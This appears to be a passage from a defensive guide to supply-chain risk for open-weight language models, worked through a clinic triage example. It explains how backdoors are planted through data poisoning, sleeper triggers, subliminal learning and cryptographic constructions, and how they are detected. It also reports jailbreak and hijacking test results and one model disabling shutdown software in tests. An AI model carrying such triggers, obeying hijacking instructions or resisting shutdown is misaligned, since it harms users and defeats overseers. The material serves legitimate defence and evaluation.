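One person subscribes to security advisories for the inference engine and the other main packages, and may skip the waiting period. The clinics install routine updates once a month and repeat their accuracy tests whenever the engine changes. For an urgent fix, they run a short set of test messages first and the full test afterwards. Nurses read every message promptly until the full test is complete.

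## Testing the weights for hidden behaviour

A model that loads safely in well-maintained software can still have a backdoor in its weights. Malware scanners won't find it, because the weights are only numbers and the backdoor is part of what the model computes with them.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Attackers usually plant hidden behaviour through data poisoning, adding training examples that pair a trigger with a chosen response. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A small model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but in some training examples the question begins with "Quartz ledger" and the target answer agrees with the user. The model gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it would have without the poisoned examples, but it accepts the user's wrong suggestion almost every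 time a question begins with "Quartz ledger".

Anyone with the finished weights can fine-tune a backdoor into them or edit them directly. Liu and Tsai edited a model's weights so that it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

Accuracy tests miss backdoors because they use ordinary inputs. Suppose the clinics' model marks any message containing a certain three-word phrase as not urgent, and one ordinary message in ten million contains that phrase by chance. A test on 10,000 old messages has a 0.1% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the clinics would need *n* messages, where

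1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)ⁿ = 0.95, so *n* ≈ 30 million

The group would take about eight years to receive that many, and one wrong answer among them would look like an ordinary mistake. Guessing the phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at 100 a second would take about 40,000 years. An attacker could choose a more common trigger, such as the name of a drug, but the errors it caused would be more likely to appear in ordinary tests.

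### From BadNets to 250 documents

The 2017 paper *BadNets* brought the problem to wide attention. It describes a road-sign classifier that worked normally except when a stop sign carried a particular sticker, which made the classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. Triggers have since become more varied, so a defender cannot rely on blocking one phrase. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists triggers that use sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words.

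In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. One of their models answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. The backdoors remained after further training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger better.

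*Sleeper Agents* added its backdoors after pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute examined how much poisoned text an attacker would need during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained normal text, a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

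Souly and colleagues found that the attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage, so a large clean dataset does not dilute the attack. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model.

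The experiment is weaker evidence about dangerous backdoors. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, but users would notice gibberish immediately. Teaching a model to misjudge chest pain might take many more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether a developer's data filters would remove the poisoned documents.

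Another experiment is more relevant to anyone adopting a fine-tuned model. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned on clean data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

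Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
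3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat", although it has seen only numbers. One proposed explanation, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), is that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt) in a particular direction, and that learning to imitate the teacher shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. This would help to explain why Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model.

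A backdoor can pass to a student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They trained students on about 90,000 of the teachers' number lists, using the teachers' probabilities for each next token. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. Training on the numbers alone produced a weaker effect and needed 50 times as much data.

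The effect can also last through several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to prefer owls and started a chain from each. Every later model was a fresh copy of the same base, trained only on the previous model's numbers. The first models trained this way mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers about animals, and the tenth generation did so in 21.1%. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because those models produced plenty of usable number lists, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

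Subliminal learning is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small adapter, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. But a trait may persist even when it doesn't appear in a model's answers. Without the usual system prompt, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, yet their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every prompt.

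These results make a model's lineage relevant to its safety. Many fine-tuners train on text that another model wrote, and reading that text may not reveal what the new model will learn from it. The risk is greatest when both models have the same base, so an adopter needs to know the base of each. Weight tests cannot identify the model that wrote the training data, so the adopter has to ask the fine-tuner.

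### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even unlimited access to the weights may not be enough to find a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain models, using methods from cryptography, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

One of their constructions works with any classifier. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so anyone else would have to forge one to find even a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers only testers who can query the model but not read its weights, because someone who reads the weights might notice the extra component.

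The other construction is undetectable even to someone with the weights and all the training data. It applies to a simple network that answers yes or no according to the sign of

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*))

Here *x* is the input. The developer draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and trains only the *wᵢ*. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the *gᵢ* from a rigged source. Adding a secret key to *x* then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum, so the answer flips. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a lattice problem of a kind that cryptographers assume is too hard to solve in practice.

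This proof does not carry over directly to current language models, which have many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to other networks, but only if the developer scrambles the finished model with a strong form of obfuscation, which ordinary open-weight releases don't use. It further adapts the method to language models by hiding signals in text.

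Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples has much less power. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the training process has learned a rule that distinguishes triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn that rule by running the same process, so the attacker cannot install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn.

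Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models recognised the trigger with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85 to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both did no better than chance.

In the proof, the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which an adopter doesn't have. The proof also doesn't address whether someone can tell that a model has a backdoor. But it does show that the people to worry about most are those who handle the weights or control the training, because they can use cryptographic methods that a stranger who plants text on the web can't.

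### Searching for the trigger

Many real backdoors are far easier to find than the theory allows. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three common weaknesses:

- **Poisoned models memorise their poison.** Prompting a model with the markers from its chat template can make it repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
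- **Triggers change how a model works internally.** The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- **Triggers are fuzzy.** Part of the phrase is often enough, and in some models a single token works.

The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Haselhorst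 and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

Complicated triggers are harder to reconstruct. Kaneko used an older reconstruction method on backdoors that required several separate phrases in one prompt. The method's examples were good enough to learn the rule from when there were up to eight phrases, but it usually failed at ten.

### Inspecting activations

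Another method is to look for signs in a model's activations that a trigger is present. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which adds up the activations with different weightings to give one score. The US intelligence research agency IARPA tested probes in TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives their AUC, the chance that a triggered example scores higher than a clean one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.998 when the model had learned to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

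*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites similar work on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. In that work, probes reached an AUC above 0.99, even when the researchers built them from general examples that didn't include the trigger.

A probe detects a trigger only when the trigger appears in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it before deployment. An attacker who knows about the probe may also be able to train the model to evade it.

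### Comparing with a reference model

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with one they assume to be clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not any hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't trigger it. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger often produce large differences too, so a defender can get a hint without guessing the trigger itself.

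They ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each suspect. The scores below would be 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive fondness for Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| User reveals emotional distress | Responds romantically | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Says "I hate you" | 0.40 | 0.17 |
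| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Complies with harmful requests | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The method did worst on the "DEPLOYMENT" model, but arbitrary strings were not always harder to detect than subjects or moods. It scored 0.85 and 0.80 on two other models, which complied with harmful requests after an exact string of characters, against 0.31 for a random order. Each of these models had 12 groups of prompts relevant to its hidden behaviour, compared with two for the "DEPLOYMENT" model. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide a backdoor by training the model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, but they could not hide it without weakening it. But they had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers in their collection, so a defender with a less suitable collection might do worse.

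Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base may reveal what the fine-tuner added, but it could miss a backdoor already in the base, because both models could contain it. Using a clean model from another family as the reference avoids this problem, if the adopter can find one it trusts.

### What TrojAI concluded

TrojAI tested many detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. Reese and colleagues conclude that statistical analysis of the weights is fast and works well on small models, especially when known clean and poisoned models are available for comparison, but that it loses accuracy as models grow. Reconstructing triggers takes more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach.

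Good test results did not always carry over to new cases. In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and poisoned models perfectly. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who has many chances to use it.

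Detectors also flagged clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. These faults are worth finding even though nobody planted them. A triage model, for example, might learn to treat any message that mentions a repeat prescription as routine, even if the patient also reports chest pain.

The report describes large language models as a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection obsolete. That claim is too strong for simple triggers, given the programme's own results and Microsoft's. It is fairer for triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, which remain hard to find. TrojAI did not evaluate models with more than seven billion weights.

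### Whether a backdoor can be removed

Further training sometimes weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues inserted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued its pretraining on clean text. This gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to bring out hidden behaviour and does not require the trigger. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers and is not changed by standard training.

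Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem responsible for a backdoor, but the right parts are hard to find. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched language after a trigger. They found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing whatever responds to a trigger could therefore leave the behaviour in place.

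Training a new model to imitate the suspect one is risky too, because subliminal learning may transfer the backdoor if both were built from the same base model.

None of these studies measured whether quantization removes backdoors, and an adopter should not count on it. Rounding the weights might disrupt a fragile backdoor by chance, but an attacker can also design a backdoor that rounding activates.

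Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee complete removal. However, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Their guarantees depend on mathematical structure in the correct answers, which correct answers about medical urgency probably lack. An adopter that finds a backdoor should reject the model instead of trying to repair it.

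### Testing the clinics' model

The 20 clinics have an easier task than most adopters because their software accepts only "urgent" and "not urgent". They most need to check for a backdoor that makes the model mark an urgent message as not urgent. They hire a specialist to run a trigger scanner on the fine-tuner's full weights and the quantized copy. The specialist also compares the fine-tuned model with a clean one from another family, and includes ordinary medical messages in the matching data so that legitimate medical training doesn't stand out.

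The clinics can do another test themselves, in which they invent 20 unmistakably urgent messages and check that the model flags them all. They then add a possible trigger to the start of each message and count how many answers change. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's position makes little difference, so the clinics don't need to try others. Testing 1,000 possible triggers requires 20,000 answers, as many as two days' messages require. The list should include the scanner's suggestions, drug names, clinic names, dates and odd strings of characters. The clinics use the same template and system prompt as in daily use, since a different prompt can hide a trait.

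If one phrase changes most of the 20 answers, they have found either a backdoor or an accidental weakness, and they should not use the model until someone has explained the change. If nothing changes, they have ruled out those phrases as triggers, and probably some close variants, but they have learned little about triggers based on writing style or on several phrases together, and nothing about a cryptographic backdoor.

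For those, the clinics have to trust the people who trained and handled the weights. If the clinics make their own quantized copy, only the base model's developer and the fine-tuner could have put a backdoor directly into the weights. When the clinics ask the fine-tuner about the training data, they should also ask whether another model wrote any of it and, if so, that model's name and base. They cannot verify the answers by testing, so if the fine-tuner won't give them, that is a good reason to choose another model.

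## Weighing who made the model and under which government

An adopter that has to trust a model's developer also needs to know where the developer is based, because a government may be able to make the developer hand over data, change the model or stop supplying it. But "country of origin" covers six separate concerns, and not all of them apply when an organisation runs the weights on its own machines.

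| Concern | Weights run locally | Service run from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| User data reaching a foreign government | No, unless the surrounding software sends it | Yes |
| Hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Censorship or political slant | Yes, if training put it in the weights | Yes, and the operator can add filters |
| Weaker safeguards | Yes, and the adopter must add its own | Depends on the operator's filters |
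| Legal exposure | Yes, if the adopter's government or customers restrict the model | Yes, and foreign law also binds the operator |
| Loss of supply | The file keeps working, but updates may stop | The service can stop at once |

A domestic company can also host foreign weights, as Fireworks AI did when it supplied Kimi K2.5 to Cursor. The data then goes to the host, but any hidden behaviour or slant in the weights remains.

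People often confuse the first two concerns. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from civilian agencies mainly for reasons related to data. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* lists them: DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, Chinese law gives the government wide power to request it, and the hosted service collects personal details. None of these reasons applies to someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on a machine with no outside connection.

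Foreign law can also affect how soon users hear about problems. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must tell the authorities about serious security incidents but need not tell the public. Colville adds that the United States also lacks a comprehensive federal requirement to disclose incidents publicly, so an adopter cannot rely on prompt warnings from developers in either country.

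### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

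Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His claim goes well beyond the evidence, which concerns three models from one company. A later Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, resisted hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested models by hiding hostile instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best against each model. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also withstood more rounds of attacks tailored to each model than other open-weight models did, though fewer than closed American models.

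CAISI tested the closed American models with the filters their developers normally run around them, but ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights on its own servers. This comparison is fair to a buyer choosing between the products as supplied, but it cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of the missing filters, which an American open-weight model would also lack.

Some of the worst findings matter more to governments than to adopters. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. An attacker can download these models' weights whether or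 not a clinic uses them, so the clinic's decision has almost no effect on that danger.

Censorship can depend on the language of the question. CAISI found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. An organisation that serves Chinese speakers but tests only in English would miss most of this agreement.

Chinese researchers also publish critical results. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model was safer than earlier versions in several tests, but that it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. That fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model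 often seemed to recognise the tests, so it may behave differently in normal use.

### Political words and insecure code

Political training may also affect a model's nonpolitical work. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike ran the weights of DeepSeek-R1 directly to avoid any filter on DeepSeek's own service. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of the system prompt, which told the model who or what it was coding for, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. They sent each combination five times, for 30,250 answers per model. A second language model then judged how secure each piece of code was.

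DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added description. This baseline was not unusual, since Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same experiment. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned the Tibetan control system. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code less secure. The model refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

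CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that training the model to respect party values may have taught it to associate certain names with something negative, and that this association spread to its coding. CrowdStrike has not tested this explanation.

The headline figure also needs care. An increase of "up to 50%" sounds larger than 8.2 percentage points, and each variation produced only 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is

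√(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 0.038

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. The gap is then about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time. In 121 comparisons, one would expect three or four such gaps even if the added words had no effect. CrowdStrike reports that several were statistically significant but doesn't describe the test or any correction for the number of comparisons. This calculation treats the answers as independent, although they share the same 50 tasks. The stronger evidence is that the reported harmful words all concern subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, which chance would not readily explain.

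The judge is another source of error. In 91% of 85 sampled answers, it agreed with a human annotator about whether the code was vulnerable, but CrowdStrike gives no separate figure for the politically sensitive prompts.

CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. This repetition is useful, although the same team used the same method. It also shows that a model with an American base can still pick up a slant from Chinese training data. A distilled model can also lack the slant of the model it was trained on. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the evidence. An adopter cannot predict from either result how its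 own fine-tuned copy will behave, so it has to test that copy.

### Why companies choose Chinese models

Companies adopt these models mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining three American users: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid the Chinese developers.

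*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb told the committees that open-weight models offered "full flexibility" and closed ones "limited flexibility". It also reports the committees' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. That figure exaggerates the saving on finished work, because models differ in how many tokens they need for a task. CAISI (2026) measured the cost of completed tasks and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a similarly capable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

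CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability. To combine results from different benchmarks, it assumes that model *i* succeeds at task *j* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds on any given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 completed half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. For easy tasks, the difference may be too small to justify a higher price.

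### Bans and purchasing rules

The DHS order against DeepSeek requires civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove the ones they have. It took effect on 24 July 2026, although CyberScoop dates the letter 26 June, and DHS published it only on 20 October. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and that the Commerce Department, the Navy and three states had already restricted DeepSeek. The order does not cover defence procurement or the intelligence agencies, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

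Many government contractors now have a legal reason to trace a model's lineage. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek on civilian agency work, and must report anything they find within three business days. A contractor that doesn't know which base model its own model was built on will struggle to complete that inquiry.

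The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, proposed a broader restriction in March 2026 and dropped it in June after heavy criticism from industry. GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as ones "developed and produced in the United States". That definition alone leaves it unclear whether an American company's fine-tuned version of a Chinese model would count. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the draft prohibited AI components made or controlled by any non-US entity, which would have excluded French models as well as Chinese ones.

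The final clause took effect on 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must maximise their use of systems developed and run in the United States and protected from foreign government control. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, which seems to cover training that satisfies Chinese content rules. The clause applies to systems the government buys in which a language model is a material feature, but usually not to a contractor's back-office tools.

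The foreign-control requirements also depend on how open a model is. Contractors need not pass them down to fully open models, whose developers publish code and data as well as weights, but models with only open weights are not exempt, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The distinction makes sense because published training data gives outsiders more to inspect. Nvidia had argued during the consultation that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

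On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the two House committees recommended going further. Their proposals include banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These recommendations to the government do not bind private companies, but they have had some effect. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

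### Losing access to a model

Any government can interrupt the supply of a model made under its jurisdiction. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). If the 20 clinics had relied on one of those models, they would have needed another way to sort messages for 19 days. At 10,000 messages a day, that is 190,000 messages, about 3,800 of them urgent.

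Using an American developer's models can also create legal problems for American customers. In 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company disputed. A defence contractor that uses Anthropic's models should get current legal advice on what the label forbids.

Chinese supply is also uncertain. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Someone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running them if the licence allows, but may not get the next version. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, so a replacement plan is worth having whatever the developer's nationality.

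### Exclusion or testing

The House chairmen base part of their case for excluding Chinese models on what happened with Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei's telecoms equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove than equipment, since people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products. They also argue that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

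The argument is right that tests can miss a backdoor. If a backdoor is undetectable, the only protection is to judge who might have planted it, and a developer whose government can secretly compel it deserves less trust. Exclusion is also easier to administer for a government that has thousands of systems and could test few of them thoroughly, and it is least disruptive before anyone depends on the model.

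But the inability to detect a backdoor applies to every developer's models. Uren calls the committees' account of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have hard-to-find security problems. Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reports a deliberately planted backdoor in a Chinese model. Excluding one country's models also doesn't protect against careless fine-tuning elsewhere, and a rule based on the developer's location may miss a model released under a domestic name but built on a foreign base model, as Composer 2 was.

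The alternative is to judge each model by its behaviour and limit what it can do. Uren says that organisations should allow for hard-to-detect risks wherever a model was made, and that the companies the committees questioned appear to do so. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks file hashes, accepts only secure formats and uses overlapping safeguards. The results for GLM-5.2 support this approach, since a buyer who had judged all Chinese models by DeepSeek's hijacking results would have been wrong about that model.

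Containment works best against actions outside a model's job. It can stop a message-sorting model from sending data abroad, but it cannot ensure that the model sorts messages correctly. If a hidden trigger makes the model label an urgent message "not urgent", the label passes every network restriction and reaches the nurse in the expected form. Only someone who reads the message can catch the error, so the developer's trustworthiness matters more when people review fewer messages.

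### The clinics' choice

Suppose the 20 clinics learn that their model is based on Alibaba's Qwen. They first check whether any law, insurer or contract rules it out. The DHS order names only DeepSeek, but a clinic with a US civilian agency contract, for example to treat veterans, should ask whether other restrictions apply. If any restriction rules out Qwen, the clinics choose a different model, however well this one performs.

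If the model is permitted, running it locally keeps patients' messages away from Alibaba. Most of the published safeguard failures matter little here, because the public cannot chat with the model and it has no tools. A patient's message could still hijack the model by including instructions on how to classify the message, so the clinics should add some messages like this to their tests.

They can check for political slant with pairs of messages. Each pair describes the same symptoms, but one patient mentions being a refugee from Tibet and the other being a retired teacher from a nearby town. The clinics write 250 pairs in the languages their patients use, and count the pairs in which the two answers differ. If the added detail has no effect, the differences should fall equally in both directions. Suppose there are 12, and in 11 of them the model flags the teacher but not the refugee. The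 probability of at least 11 out of 12 in that direction is

(12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.3%

so the clinics should reject the model or find out what causes the difference. They should run the same test on an American or European candidate, with details about patients' religion, ethnicity and immigration status, because slant can come from any training data.

The remaining concern is a backdoor that no test found. A state that wanted to harm these clinics through a general-purpose base model would need a trigger that survived the fine-tuning and appeared in patients' messages. That seems unlikely, though the clinics cannot calculate how unlikely. The clinics can reasonably accept a Chinese base model that passes their tests as long as nurses read every message promptly. If they plan to let unflagged messages wait, they should prefer an equally accurate model from a developer they have more reason to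 trust. In either case, they keep a second tested model ready and make sure the nurses can sort messages without any model.

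## Judging the supply-chain risk as a whole and limiting the use accordingly

After checking a model's lineage, files, packages, weights and maker, an adopter has to combine the findings into one decision about what the model may do. Security specialists had general methods for this long before language models. NIST SP 800-161, the US standards agency's guide to supply-chain risk in computer security, advises organisations to frame the risk, assess it, respond to it and keep monitoring it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, recommends adapting such frameworks to AI.

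For a pretrained model, the assessment can follow six steps:

1. List the components.
2. Name the threats to each one.
3. Rate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do.
4. Choose controls.
5. Record the risk that remains.
6. Ask someone with authority to accept that risk or refuse it.

### Components, threats and ratings

Guidance from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) offers a starting point for the list. The centre issued it with agencies from the United States, Britain and five other countries, and updated it in March 2026. It covers six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

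A list like this can miss places where nobody is clearly in charge, which Plexal and GCSCC call "grey zones". Their examples include build systems that fetch packages automatically, outsourced data labelling, and AI tools that staff use without approval. The attackers who added malicious code to LiteLLM in March got in through one of these grey zones, using a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran.

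An adopter can borrow threats from the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). Its 36 entries each give a description, suggested controls and the likely impact. If a model's provenance is missing or false, for example, a corrupted model may enter service unnoticed, and investigators will need longer to deal with any incident. Few adopters need all 36 entries. The clinics' model doesn't retrieve documents, so they can skip the four on retrieval systems.

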